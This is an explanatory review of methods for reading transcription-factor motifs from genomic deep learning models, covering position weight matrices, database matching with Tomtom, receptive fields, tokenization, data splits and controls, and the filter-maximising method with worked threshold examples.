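# Reading motifs from the activations of genomic sequence models: filter, attention and norm methods compared

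## What genomic sequence models compute and what it means to find a motif in them

Genomic sequence models are neural networks that compute a prediction from a stretch of DNA, a string of the bases A, C, G and T. Sequence-to-function models predict laboratory measurements, such as how much of a certain protein binds along the stretch, how accessible the chromatin (DNA and the proteins that package it) is, or how much RNA a cell makes from a gene. Biologists use such models to estimate what a mutation does and to generate hypotheses. A network that predicts protein binding from sequence alone has probably learned some of the short DNA patterns associated with binding. Researchers use several interpretation methods to try to recover those patterns from the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

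### Transcription factors and their motifs

Most of the patterns of interest belong to transcription factors, proteins that bind particular short stretches of DNA and help regulate genes. A factor can bind sites that vary somewhat in sequence, and its motif describes that variable pattern, typically about 6 to 20 bases long. In a living cell, binding also depends on conditions such as local chromatin accessibility, the shape of the DNA and the presence of other proteins (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025, *JASPAR 2026*). A site that matches a motif well may therefore have nothing bound to it.

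The simplest way to write a motif down is a consensus sequence, the preferred base at each position, with extra letters for ties (R for A or G, for instance). A consensus drops the strength of each preference. A position weight matrix (PWM) keeps it. To make one, a researcher lines up known binding sites and counts the bases in each column. Take sixteen sites, four bases long, with invented counts:

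| Position | A | C | G | T | Entropy (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Dividing each count by 16 gives a frequency PWM. Dividing each frequency f by that base's background frequency and taking the base-2 logarithm gives a log-odds PWM. If all four bases are equally common, the background frequency is 0.25 and each entry is log₂(f / 0.25). A frequency of 1 then becomes 2, 0.5 becomes 1, 0.25 becomes 0 and 0.125 becomes −1. Both tables are called PWMs, and *Inherent limitations of probabilistic models for protein-DNA binding specificity* also lists binding energies and abstract scores as possible entries, so it is worth checking which kind a paper means.

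A sequence's log-odds score is the sum of the scores of its bases. GATC scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4, so it is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely under the motif as in random DNA. A base with a count of zero at some position scores minus infinity there, which rules out any site that has it at that position. The usual fix is to add a pseudocount. Adding one to every cell raises the zero frequencies in the first column to 1/20, for a score of about −2.3, and lowers the score of G there from 2 to about 1.8.

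The last two columns of the table measure how strongly each position favors some bases over others. Entropy is H = −Σ f log₂ f, summed over the four bases, and ranges from 0 bits for a position with a single base to 2 bits for an even mixture. Information content, for equal background frequencies, is 2 − H. A sequence logo shows each position as a stack of letters whose total height is the information content, with each letter's share of the height equal to its frequency. In the example, the second position would show an A and a T of half a bit each. Schneider and Stephens introduced this display in *Sequence logos* (1990). Information content summed over positions also roughly indicates how rare a motif is. A motif with ten fully conserved positions has 20 bits and occurs by chance about once in a million positions of random DNA. The toy motif has 3.25 bits and would occur about once in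 ten positions.

Correcting for small samples and for background composition can change a logo noticeably. Small samples make columns look more conserved than they are. In *WebLogo*, Crooks, Hon and colleagues (2004) consider this error significant below about 20 DNA sequences. For the sixteen sites above, the standard correction subtracts about 0.14 bits per column. If the surrounding DNA is 30% A and 20% G, the right measure is the relative entropy Σ f log₂(f / q), where q is the background frequency. A column that is always A then holds 1.7 bits, and one that is always G holds 2.3.

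A PWM also treats positions as independent. Suppose a factor binds AT and TA at two neighbouring positions but never AA or TT. The PWM's two columns would each be half A and half T, the same as for a factor that binds all four pairs. Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters in practice. MacIsaac and Fraenkel (2006), in *Practical Strategies for Discovering Regulatory DNA Sequence Motifs*, cite evidence that a PWM is usually a very good approximation, while Ovek Baydar and colleagues stress that interactions between bases can be critical. Even when a deep network learns such an interaction, a PWM drawn from the network can't represent it.

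### Matching a motif to a database

Once a method has produced a PWM, researchers nearly always check whether it resembles a known one. JASPAR is an open database of such profiles. Its 2026 release has 2,633 non-redundant profiles in the main collection, 1,019 of them for vertebrates. Curators add a profile to this collection only when separate evidence in the literature supports it. Another 1,231 profiles without that support are in a collection labelled unvalidated.

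The standard tool for the comparison is Tomtom, which Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying similarity between motifs*, introduced. Nobody knows in advance how two motifs should line up, or whether they describe the same DNA strand, so Tomtom slides the query along each database motif without gaps and tries both orientations. For every alignment it adds up the similarities of the paired columns and converts the sum to a p-value. The null distribution for that p-value comes from comparing the query's columns with all the columns in the database. Tomtom keeps the smallest p-value, p*, and corrects it for the N alignments tried:

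p = 1 − (1 − p*)ᴺ

Multiplying p by the number of motifs in the database gives the E-value, the number of equally good matches to expect by chance. For example, a query of 10 columns and a target of 12 can overlap at 21 offsets, which gives 42 alignments counting both orientations. If the best alignment has a p-value of one in a million, correcting for the 42 alignments gives p ≈ 0.00004, and the E-value against the 1,019 vertebrate profiles is about 0.04. This match would have failed the retrieval test used by Gupta and colleagues, which required an E-value of 0.01 or less.

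Tomtom's p-values are well calibrated. Gupta and colleagues shuffled the columns of database motifs and computed 291,000 p-values, and these rarely differed from the distribution expected by chance by more than a factor of two. Speed used to be the practical limit, but *Tomtom-lite* (Schreiber, 2025) largely solved this problem by comparing all of JASPAR 2024 with itself in about 6 seconds, while the original takes 40 minutes.

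A low E-value means that two tables are more similar than chance would explain. It seldom identifies one protein, because factors from the same structural family often have very similar profiles; JASPAR summarises its vertebrate collection in 233 family profiles. The lack of a match doesn't prove that a pattern is an artefact, because the database may not cover the factor. The 2026 JASPAR release also includes 353 motif patterns for 240 human factors, which its makers extracted from 1,259 trained neural networks using output attribution, a method that scores input bases by their contribution to a prediction. A match to that collection is a match between one network's pattern and another's, though the makers also checked the patterns against binding experiments done outside cells.

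### From one-hot DNA to a prediction

A network operates on numbers, so the first step, called one-hot encoding, turns each base into four of them: A becomes 1,0,0,0, C becomes 0,1,0,0, and so on. A sequence of L bases becomes a table x with L rows and a single 1 in each row.

A convolutional layer then slides a set of filters along the table. A filter of width k has a weight W for each base at each of its k positions, plus one constant β. Its activation at position i, with the common rule that negative values become zero, is

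aᵢ = max(0, β + Σⱼ Σ_b W[j, b] · x[i + j − 1, b])

where j runs from 1 to k and b over the four bases. Since each row of x has a single 1, the inner sum merely picks out one weight per position, and the filter scores a window just as a log-odds PWM does. Give a filter the log-odds scores of the toy motif (with some large negative number in the empty cells) and set β to −2. GATC then produces an activation of 2, and GACC, which has a rarer base in the third position, produces 0.

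People look for motifs in filters because of this likeness, but training does not force the weights to be log-odds scores. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, warn that unconstrained weights can exaggerate or understate a sequence's importance. They also describe the more common practice of building the PWM from the sequences that activate the filter most. Filters in later convolutional layers take the activations of earlier filters as input, so their weights do not correspond to bases. These filters respond to arrangements of patterns over a wider receptive field (the stretch of input DNA that can influence an activation).

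Pooling layers between convolutions shorten the sequence. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small group of neighbours, so it reduces 0, 2, 0, 0.5 to 2 and discards the exact position of the 2. Seven rounds of pooling that each halve the length turn 128 bases into one position.

The hidden state hᵢ is the list of all activations at position i in a given layer. In a convolutional layer with 300 filters, it is a vector of 300 numbers. The hidden-state norm is the Euclidean length of this vector, √(Σ h²).

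Self-attention moves information between distant positions. The layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to obtain a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, gives a score for the pair. The softmax function turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1:

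αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output at position i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, a weighted average of the values, which the network then usually adds to the old hidden state. A layer runs several such computations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. For each position i, the weights αᵢⱼ sum to 1 over j, but the total weight that a position receives from all the others is not fixed, and people read this total as a sign of importance.

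An output head, a small set of final layers unrelated to the attention heads, converts the last hidden states into predictions. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which many tasks share one trunk of layers and each task has its own head. One hidden state may therefore contribute to thousands of predicted measurements, called tracks, and a pattern that matters for one track may be irrelevant to another.

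### Current models

Early sequence-to-function models such as DeepSEA and Basset made yes-or-no predictions about short windows of DNA. Newer models predict the measured signal along the sequence. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) introduced Enformer, which brought self-attention to the task and could use DNA up to 100,000 bases away. Enformer predicts 5,313 tracks in bins of 128 bases, according to *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*. AlphaGenome, presented in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), takes in a million bases and predicts at up to single-base resolution.

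AlphaGenome has a convolutional encoder, a transformer (a stack of self-attention layers) that works on 128-base positions, and a decoder that returns to fine resolution, according to *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study that applied the model. Skip connections carry activations from the encoder straight to the decoder, so a motif can affect the output without passing through the transformer. A motif's absence from the transformer's hidden states therefore would not prove that the model ignores it.

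Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) announced AlphaGenome's successor in *AlphaGenome 2* on 11 November 2026. It keeps the million-base input and a similar architecture but takes a second input, the tissue, cell type or cell state to predict for. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues explain in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that this condition adjusts the hidden states throughout the network, starting from the earliest layers. The same DNA can therefore give different activations for a liver cell and a neuron, so a description of the windows that most activate a filter is incomplete unless it names the condition. Plain convolutional networks, such as BPNet for protein binding and ChromBPNet for accessibility, remain in wide use alongside these large models, and Nagai and colleagues note that well-tuned ones sometimes match transformers.

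Genomic language models such as Nucleotide Transformer, HyenaDNA and Evo are instead trained to fill in hidden bases or continue a sequence, without functional measurements. Nagai and colleagues argue that this task suits regulatory DNA poorly because evolution preserves a regulatory region's function more than its exact bases, many different sequences can have the same function, and functional sites are sparse, so most of the training signal comes from background sequence. They report that models pretrained on whole genomes often have less informative representations in human regulatory regions than sequence-to-function models do. A result about attention or norms in a language model is therefore weak evidence about a sequence-to-function model like Enformer.

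Some models are both language models and sequence-to-function models. Boshar, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale*, first trained Nucleotide Transformer v3 as a language model, to restore hidden bases in 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. They then trained it further on 15,889 functional tracks from nine species while continuing the first task, which made it a sequence-to-function model as well.

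### Three methods and three claims

The filter-maximising method collects the input windows that most activate a filter, aligns them and counts their bases to form a frequency PWM. The accumulated-attention method scores each position by the attention it receives, summed or averaged over querying positions, heads or layers. The hidden-state norm method scores each position by the length of its hidden-state vector. The attention and norm methods only score positions, so building a PWM from them also requires cutting out the high-scoring stretches from many sequences and aligning them.

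The claim that a model "has learned" a motif can mean any of three things. The first is that the motif activates a unit, meaning that a filter or hidden unit gives higher values on sequences that contain the motif than on comparable sequences that do not. Of the three, this is closest to what the filter-maximising method measures, although a list of top-scoring windows does not show what else activates the unit at more moderate levels.

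Finding a motif may also mean that its presence can be decoded from the activations. The usual test trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a layer's hidden states whether the input contained the motif, then scores it on held-out sequences. A probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because the one-hot input already contains every motif in full and a layer of random filters can preserve much of that information. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present in the layer, and comparing the network with an untrained copy helps to show whether training contributed.

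In the strongest sense, finding a motif means finding a pattern that changes the model's prediction, which only an intervention can test. Nagai and colleagues distinguish removing a pattern from a sequence, which tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, from inserting it into randomised sequences and averaging the results, which tests whether it is sufficient. *In silico* mutagenesis is also an intervention, in which input bases are changed one at a time and the prediction is recorded. A language model predicts base probabilities, so an effect on its predictions is not direct evidence about binding or expression.

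Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Suppose a filter responds perfectly to GATC, but the output head gives it a weight of zero and no other route carries the pattern to the output. The pattern activates a unit and a probe can find it, but deleting it from the input doesn't change the prediction. Or suppose one filter detects the left half of a motif, another detects the right half, and a later layer adds their outputs. Deleting the motif now changes the prediction, although no first-layer filter responds to the whole motif. Someone reading those filters one by one would report two fragments, which may not match anything in JASPAR.

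The intervention test measures only how the model responds when a pattern is deleted. Nagai and colleagues point out that models with high accuracy on unseen parts of the genome can still behave inconsistently when someone alters the sequence. Finding out whether a cell would respond to the same deletion requires an experiment on cells.

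## Choosing the sequences, the layer and the stretch of DNA behind each activation

The filter, attention and norm methods all start from a table of activations that a layer of the network produces for each input sequence. To turn that table into a motif, a researcher has to know which bases each row depends on and choose suitable input sequences, including controls that lack the motif.

### The receptive field of a convolutional layer

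The window behind an activation in the first layer is exactly as wide as the filter. For deeper layers its size follows from the width k and the stride s of every layer up to that point, where the stride is the number of positions a layer moves between one output and the next. Pooling counts as a layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the receptive field of layer L as

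r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

with l running from 1 to L. Each layer adds its width minus one, times the product of the earlier strides, which converts steps in that layer's input into bases.

Basset is a convenient example. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, trained it to predict from 600 bases whether a site is accessible in each of 164 cell types. *DeepGeSeq*, which describes a software library for such models, lists convolutions of width 19, 11 and 7 for a Basset network, with non-overlapping pooling of 3 after the first and 4 after the second:

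| Layer | Width | Stride | Bases per input step | Bases added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Convolution 2 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 60 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 72 | 132 |

The third convolution therefore sees 132 bases. Forgetting the pooling layers' own widths, an easy mistake, gives 121.

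The position of those 132 bases also depends on the padding, the zeros that many networks add at the ends of each layer's input. If outputs and bases are numbered from zero, output u of the third convolution covers bases 12u − P to 12u − P + 131. To get P, multiply each layer's left padding by the product of the earlier layers' strides, then add the results. Without padding, P is 0 and output 10 covers bases 120 to 251. If each convolution pads its input to preserve its length, the left paddings are 9, 5 and 3, so P = 9 + 5·3 + 3·12 = 60 and the same output covers bases 60 to 191. Ignoring this padding would shift every window by 60 bases, several times the length of a motif.

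If a network has branches or skip connections, its receptive field is the largest receptive field of any path, provided that all paths are centred on the same base. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a toy network whose paths have different centres, and the size of its receptive field changes from one output to the next.

The formula gives the bases that can influence an activation, but most of them may have little effect. Central bases reach the output by many more routes through the network than bases at the edge, which have very few. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that in image networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. In the network above, if all weights were equal and pooling took averages, about 60% of the influence on an activation in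 the third convolution would come from within 27 bases of the centre. Trained weights are not equal, so the real profile has to be measured. In long-range models, the bases with much influence can be a very small part of the receptive field. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* describes a test in which masking the distant parts of Enformer's input showed that most of its 196,000-base receptive field had very little effect on predicted expression.

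### A score for 128 bases cannot locate a motif of 6

Enformer's convolutional and pooling blocks reduce 196,608 bases to 1,536 positions before the first attention layer, so every attention weight and hidden-state norm in its transformer belongs to a bin of 128 bases. A 6-base motif lying wholly inside a bin can start at any of 123 places, and the bin's single score does not distinguish between them. A given 6-base sequence also appears by chance, on one strand or the other, in about 6% of random bins, so with hundreds of known motifs almost every bin holds several candidates. Cutting out the high-scoring bins and searching them for a shared pattern is ordinary motif discovery, with the model used only to select the sequences.

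A motif just outside a bin can also raise its score because, as Avsec and colleagues note, the convolutions take in bases from adjacent bins. They chose 128-base bins because regulatory elements containing several motifs are roughly that long, the size suited the experimental data, and smaller bins would require more computation. Attention compares every pair of positions, which makes about 2.4 million pairs per head at this resolution and would make 39 billion at single-base resolution. Getting finer positions from such a model requires either reading an earlier convolutional layer, before most of the pooling, or changing bases inside the bin and observing the output.

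### Tokens with movable boundaries

Genomic language models often read DNA in tokens, pieces of one or more bases. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the main schemes. HyenaDNA uses single bases, so each token's score applies to one base. DNABERT uses overlapping tokens of, for example, six bases, with a new token starting at every base. Each base then belongs to six tokens, and averaging their scores spreads the effect of one important base over 11 bases. Nucleotide Transformer cuts DNA into consecutive six-base tokens, so a six-base motif fits within one token in only one of the six possible alignments.

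DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. The tokens vary in length, and where one ends depends on the surrounding DNA. *EvoLen* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of TTAATTAA, a binding sequence of the transcription factor LMX1B, flanked by GCATCG and TGCAAC. A BPE tokenizer splits this stretch into GC, ATCG, TTAATT, AATGC and AAC. The last two bases of the site share a token with three flanking bases, so a score for that token cannot separate them. In the same paper, DNABERT-2's tokenizer broke vertebrate JASPAR motifs of up to 12 bases into 2.8 tokens on average and kept only 2.4% whole.

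To draw a logo or compare the scores with those of a convolutional network, a researcher must still give each base a score. One rule copies the token's score to each of its bases, and another divides it equally among them. The choice can reverse the ranking of bases. Suppose a 6-base token scores 0.6 and a 2-base token scores 0.4. Copying gives each base in the longer token 0.6 and each base in the shorter token 0.4, while dividing gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing keeps the total at 1, but copying raises it to 4.4. Converting base scores to token scores requires a corresponding choice between the mean and the sum.

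Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, compared these rules on a DNABERT-2 they had fine-tuned to classify promoters and enhancers. The model's scores agreed better with those of a convolutional network under passing on and taking the mean. They suggest that the rules that preserve totals dilute the few bases that matter within a token. The result supports passing on and taking the mean only modestly, because two models can agree and both be wrong, and because the scores were output attributions, not attention or norms. The motifs they extracted also looked similar under either way of spreading token scores. There is a case for dividing accumulated attention, because each query distributes a fixed amount. A norm has no such total, so passing it on is more natural. Neither rule recovers detail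 inside a token, and a sharp step in the resulting profile may mark only a token boundary. A pattern that appears under only one of the two rules deserves little trust.

Some tokens don't represent DNA, such as the two that DNABERT-2 adds at the start and end of the input. Kurth and colleagues found that these two received a large share of the attribution, so they removed both and rescaled the rest. Excluding such tokens, including any padding, also makes sense for attention and norms.

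### Deep layers mix context

Treating hidden state j as a description of base, bin or token j is only roughly correct in an early convolutional layer and can be quite wrong in later layers. Each attention layer adds information from other positions to the state at position j, and the next layer computes its keys from that mixture. If bin 700 receives heavy attention in the last of Enformer's 11 transformer blocks, the reason may be a motif in bin 700 or information that an earlier block copied there from bin 900.

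Models without attention also mix context. *Sequential regulatory activity prediction across chromosomes with convolutional neural networks* introduced Basenji, which pools DNA into 128-base bins, then applies dilated convolutions, filters with gaps between the positions they read. For a filter of width k and a gap setting of d, the receptive-field formula uses d(k − 1) in place of k − 1. Training also encourages language models to mix context. Sanabria, Hirsch and Poetsch, in *Distinguishing word identity and sequence context in DNA language models*, report that DNABERT learns both a token's identity and its wider sequence context.

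One can test whether the hidden state at position j reflects the local sequence by keeping the bases at j, replacing all the others with random DNA, and measuring how much the hidden state changes. If it changes a lot, its norm should not be read as a property of the local sequence.

These considerations mostly determine the choice of layer. For the filter-maximising method, the first convolution, read before pooling, is the safest choice because each activation there comes from one exact window. After pooling by 3, it is uncertain which of three neighbouring windows produced the value. Attention and norm methods involve more choices, so they have more chances of finding something by luck. Enformer, for example, has 88 attention heads, 8 in each of 11 blocks. If every head gave a meaningless pattern, about one would match a given database motif at a p-value of 0.01. It is better to choose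 the layer and heads on one set of sequences and report the result on another.

### Held-out sequences

A model can activate strongly on training sequences because it memorised them, so motifs should come from held-out sequences. Kelley and colleagues ran all their Basset analyses on the test set. But they had assigned sites to training and test sets at random, and neighbouring 600-base sites could overlap by up to 200 bases, so part of a test sequence may have been in the training data.

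Holding out whole chromosomes removes such overlaps, but the training chromosomes can still contain sequences related to those held out. To reduce this problem for Enformer, Avsec and colleagues divided the human and mouse genomes into regions of a million bases, linked any human and mouse regions that shared more than 100,000 bases of aligned sequence, and kept linked regions in the same set. Shorter shared stretches can still end up in different sets. *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* reports that the accuracy of expression models on test sequences varies with their similarity to training sequences, and that even a model that has learned nothing about gene regulation can predict accurately on sequences closely related to its training data.

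That work introduced hashFrag, a tool that can repair an existing split. According to hashFrag's *Basic usage*, it uses BLAST, a standard alignment program, to search each test sequence against a database of the training sequences. The user can then remove the test sequences that resemble training sequences, or sort the test set by similarity. Sorting can show whether a motif emerges only from test sequences with close relatives in the training set, in which case it may reflect memorisation.

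For many language models, there is no unseen human DNA to use. Zhou and colleagues, for example, pretrained theirs on every human chromosome, so the human sequences in a test set for a later classification task were already in the pretraining data, and only the labels are new.

### Repeats, near-duplicates and gaps

Near-duplicates within the set of sequences being read can also produce false motifs. Much of the human genome consists of repeats, copies of old mobile elements that remain alike over hundreds of bases. If 40 of the 100 windows behind a motif come from one repeat family and the other 60 are random, the repeat's base has a frequency of 0.55 in every column, which gives about 0.3 bits of information. Over 19 columns this adds up to 5.6 bits, a weak motif produced entirely by copying. Keeping one sequence from each group of near-duplicates prevents this. Discarding all repeats would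 also remove some working binding sites, so running the analysis both with and without them is worthwhile.

In genome files, unknown bases appear as N and repeats are often in lower case, and the encoding step must handle both. Enformer encodes N as four zeros. With this encoding, a first-layer filter applied to a window of only Ns returns its constant β, or zero if β is negative, which can put a window with no known bases among the top scorers. Removing every sequence that contains an N avoids this, but the motifs then come from a different sample of the genome. *EvoAug*, which presents a method for augmenting training data, used a version of the Basset dataset filtered this way, and its test set shrank from 71,886 sequences to 16,703.

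### Positives and controls

Positives are usually sequences where an experiment found the activity of interest, centred on the peak of the signal. Controls should resemble them in everything except the motif, but random genomic DNA seldom does. Zhou and colleagues built one benchmark by pairing regulatory elements with an equal number of random 300-base segments from outside all such elements, which balances the number of sequences but not their base composition. In the human promoter data that Kurth and colleagues used, G and C make up 62% of the positives and 48% of the negatives. At those rates, composition alone makes any 6-base string of Gs and Cs about 4.6 times as common in the positives. Models can learn such a difference, and their explanations can reflect it.

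To match GC content, a researcher sorts the positives into narrow GC bands, say two percentage points wide, and draws as many inactive genomic sequences of the same length from each band as it has positives. These controls have the repeats and spacing of natural DNA, but some contain the motif. Matching on accessibility as well helps when studying one protein's binding, because otherwise the comparison will also find motifs common to all open chromatin.

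A dinucleotide shuffle makes an artificial control from each positive by rearranging its bases while preserving the count of every adjacent pair. For example, ACAGA can become AGACA, since both contain AC, CA, AG and GA once. Preserving pair counts matters in human DNA because C followed by G is much rarer than the frequencies of C and G predict. A shuffle that preserves only single-base counts creates many extra CG pairs, so a filter that responds to CG would respond more strongly to the controls. Even a dinucleotide shuffle can recreate a short motif by chance. A given 6-base sequence appears about 0.3 times per 600 random bases, counting both strands, so several shuffles of each positive are better than one. Shuffling also destroys every other motif in the sequence, so a difference between positives and shuffles cannot be attributed to a particular pattern.

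Planted motifs help with that problem because their locations are known. *inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates random backgrounds with chosen base frequencies, inserts motif instances at set positions and orientations, and saves the coordinates. Comparing each background with and without the insertion isolates the motif's effect on the activations. These random backgrounds lack realistic dinucleotide structure, but users can also supply their own backgrounds, including shuffled or real sequences.

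### Both strands

A transcription factor can bind a site in either orientation, but the network receives only one strand as text. AGATAA on one strand appears as its reverse complement, TTATCT, on the other, and a filter that matches the first may not respond to the second. Running every sequence in both orientations solves this, provided the positions are converted back. In a sequence of length L, a window of width w that starts at position p of the reverse complement, counting from zero, starts at L − p − w on the original strand. For a 600-base input, a 19-base window that starts at 120 on the reverse complement starts at 461 on the original strand. In Enformer, bin b becomes bin 1,535 − b.

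Avsec and colleagues trained Enformer on randomly reverse-complemented sequences shifted by up to 3 bases, and for evaluation they averaged predictions over eight such variants. The training encourages similar predictions for both strands but does not make the activations alike, because different filters may handle the two orientations. Per-position attention and norm scores can be averaged over strands after the coordinates are converted. Norms should be computed before averaging, because hidden-state entries of opposite sign would otherwise cancel and shrink the norm. For filters, each window should stay in the orientation in which the filter scanned it, or the motif will mix with its own reverse complement.

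### What to record

Another person can repeat the reading only with the following details:

- The model's version and weights file, and the cell type or condition if the model takes one as input.
- The layer, filters and heads, and whether the values come from before or after the activation function, normalisation and pooling.
- The width, stride, dilation and padding of every layer up to that point, with one worked example of an activation and its genomic window.
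- For token models, the tokenizer version, the special tokens left out and the rule for converting token scores to bases.
- The genome assembly and the coordinates and strand of every sequence, with a note on whether counting starts at zero or one.
- The data split and the similarity search behind it. The hashFrag tutorial's example command, for instance, sets a word size of 7 and a threshold of 60 and skips reverse complements, all of which can affect which sequences count as related.
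- The experiment and cutoff that define the positives.
- The properties on which the controls match, the shuffling method, the number of controls per positive and the random seed.
- The treatment of Ns, repeats and near-duplicates, with the number of sequences before and after each filter.
- How scores from the two strands, and from any shifted copies, were combined.
- The activation threshold or score cutoff for selecting windows, and how many layers, heads and filters the researcher examined, including those that yielded nothing.

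## Building a motif from the windows that most activate a filter

For a filter in the first convolutional layer, the filter-maximising method has six steps:

1. Run a set of sequences through the network and record the filter's activation at every position i of every sequence n, before pooling.
2. Find the filter's largest activation over all sequences and positions.
3. Select windows by a fixed rule, such as keeping every window with more than half the largest activation.
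4. Cut out the bases behind each selected activation and stack them. The stack needs no further alignment, because the filter scored every window from the same starting point.
5. Count the bases in each column and divide by the number of windows.
6. Draw a logo and compare the PWM with a database, usually with Tomtom.

If S is the set of selected windows and |S| is their number, the frequency of base b in column j is

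F[j, b] = (1 / |S|) · Σ xₙ[i + j − 1, b]

where the sum runs over the windows (n, i) in S and counts those that have base b in column j.

The method goes back to DeepBind, a family of several hundred networks from 2015. Each predicted how strongly one protein binds to DNA or RNA, according to *Deep learning approaches for noncoding variant prioritization in neurodegenerative diseases*. DeepBind had a single convolutional layer, which made it easy to trace an activation back to the input. In *Deep Motif Dashboard*, Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) say its makers were the first to visualise a deep network for binding sites.

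Basset followed in 2016 with 300 first-layer filters. Kelley and colleagues matched 45% of them to known motifs at a q-value of 0.1, a cutoff at which about one match in ten should be false. Angermueller, Lee and colleagues (2017) applied the method to DeepCpG, a network that predicts DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA, in single cells. Only 20 of its 128 filters matched a known motif at a false discovery rate of 5%. The two match rates are weak evidence of which network learned more, because the tasks, databases and cutoffs all differed. An unmatched filter may hold only part of a motif, or it may respond to something broader, as some of Basset's did to GC content or long runs of A and T.

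### Which windows to keep

DeepBind kept the window with the highest activation in each sequence. Each sequence therefore counts once, so a sequence with twenty copies of a repeat cannot dominate the motif. But sequences without the motif also contribute a window. If 60 of 100 sequences contain a perfect site and the best windows of the other 40 are effectively random, a column that should have 2 bits of information has only 0.64. The loss is usually smaller in practice, because the best window in a sequence without a site still tends to resemble the motif.

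A threshold relative to the filter's maximum activation avoids this problem. Angermueller and colleagues kept every window with an activation above 50% of the maximum, so each sequence contributed as many windows as it had strong sites, which could be none. Their formula for the activation counts from the start of the window, but their formula for cutting out the window is centred on the position. A reimplementation that mixes the two conventions would cut off half the motif.

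Another option is to keep a fixed number of windows, such as the ten with the highest activations. This is a poor choice for short filters. A thousand random sequences of 600 bases contain any given 6-base sequence about 145 times on one strand, so the top ten windows of a 6-base filter would probably all be identical and the logo would show no variation. The top ten windows of a 19-base filter may all differ, but ten windows can only give frequencies in steps of 0.1.

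### How the threshold changes the motif

Suppose a filter of width 6 scans some sequences and gives its highest activations to five windows: AGATAA twice (activation 10), TGATAA (8), CGATAA (6) and AGATTA (5.5). At a 50% threshold all five pass. Column 5 then contains four As and one T, so its entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits and its information content is 1.28 bits. Stricter thresholds give different results:

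| Threshold | Lowest activation allowed | Windows kept | Column 1 (bits) | Column 5 (bits) | Whole motif (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.28 | 9.9 |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | 1.08 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

A 65% threshold would keep the same three windows as 70%. The filter is the same in every row, so the motif looks more certain only because the threshold is higher. The 50% motif would occur by chance about once in 960 positions, and the 90% motif about once in 4,096. These figures ignore the small-sample correction, which would be large for so few windows. With thousands of windows the correction would be close to zero, but raising the threshold would still make the motif look more certain.

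Without a pseudocount, the 70% motif also gives AGATTA a log-odds score of minus infinity, although AGATTA activates the filter at 55% of its maximum. The case studies in *DeepGeSeq* use only windows that reach 90% of the maximum, so their logos will tend to look more conserved than logos made with DeepCpG's rule, even for the same filter. Drawing the logo at two or three thresholds shows which columns depend on the threshold.

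A threshold can also make positions appear to interact. In the first layer, each base adds its own weight to the score independently of the others, so the activations above imply that a T in column 5 lowers the activation by 4.5 and a T in column 1 lowers it by 2. TGATTA would therefore have an activation of 3.5 and fail the 50% threshold. Among the windows that pass, T appears in column 5 only when column 1 is A, so someone studying them might wrongly conclude that the filter requires this combination.

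The same percentage can also be a stricter threshold for one filter than for another, because activations include the constant β. If β were −4, the weighted sums before adding it would be 14, 14, 12, 10 and 9.5. A 50% threshold on these sums would be 7, which would admit TGATTA, with a sum of 7.5.

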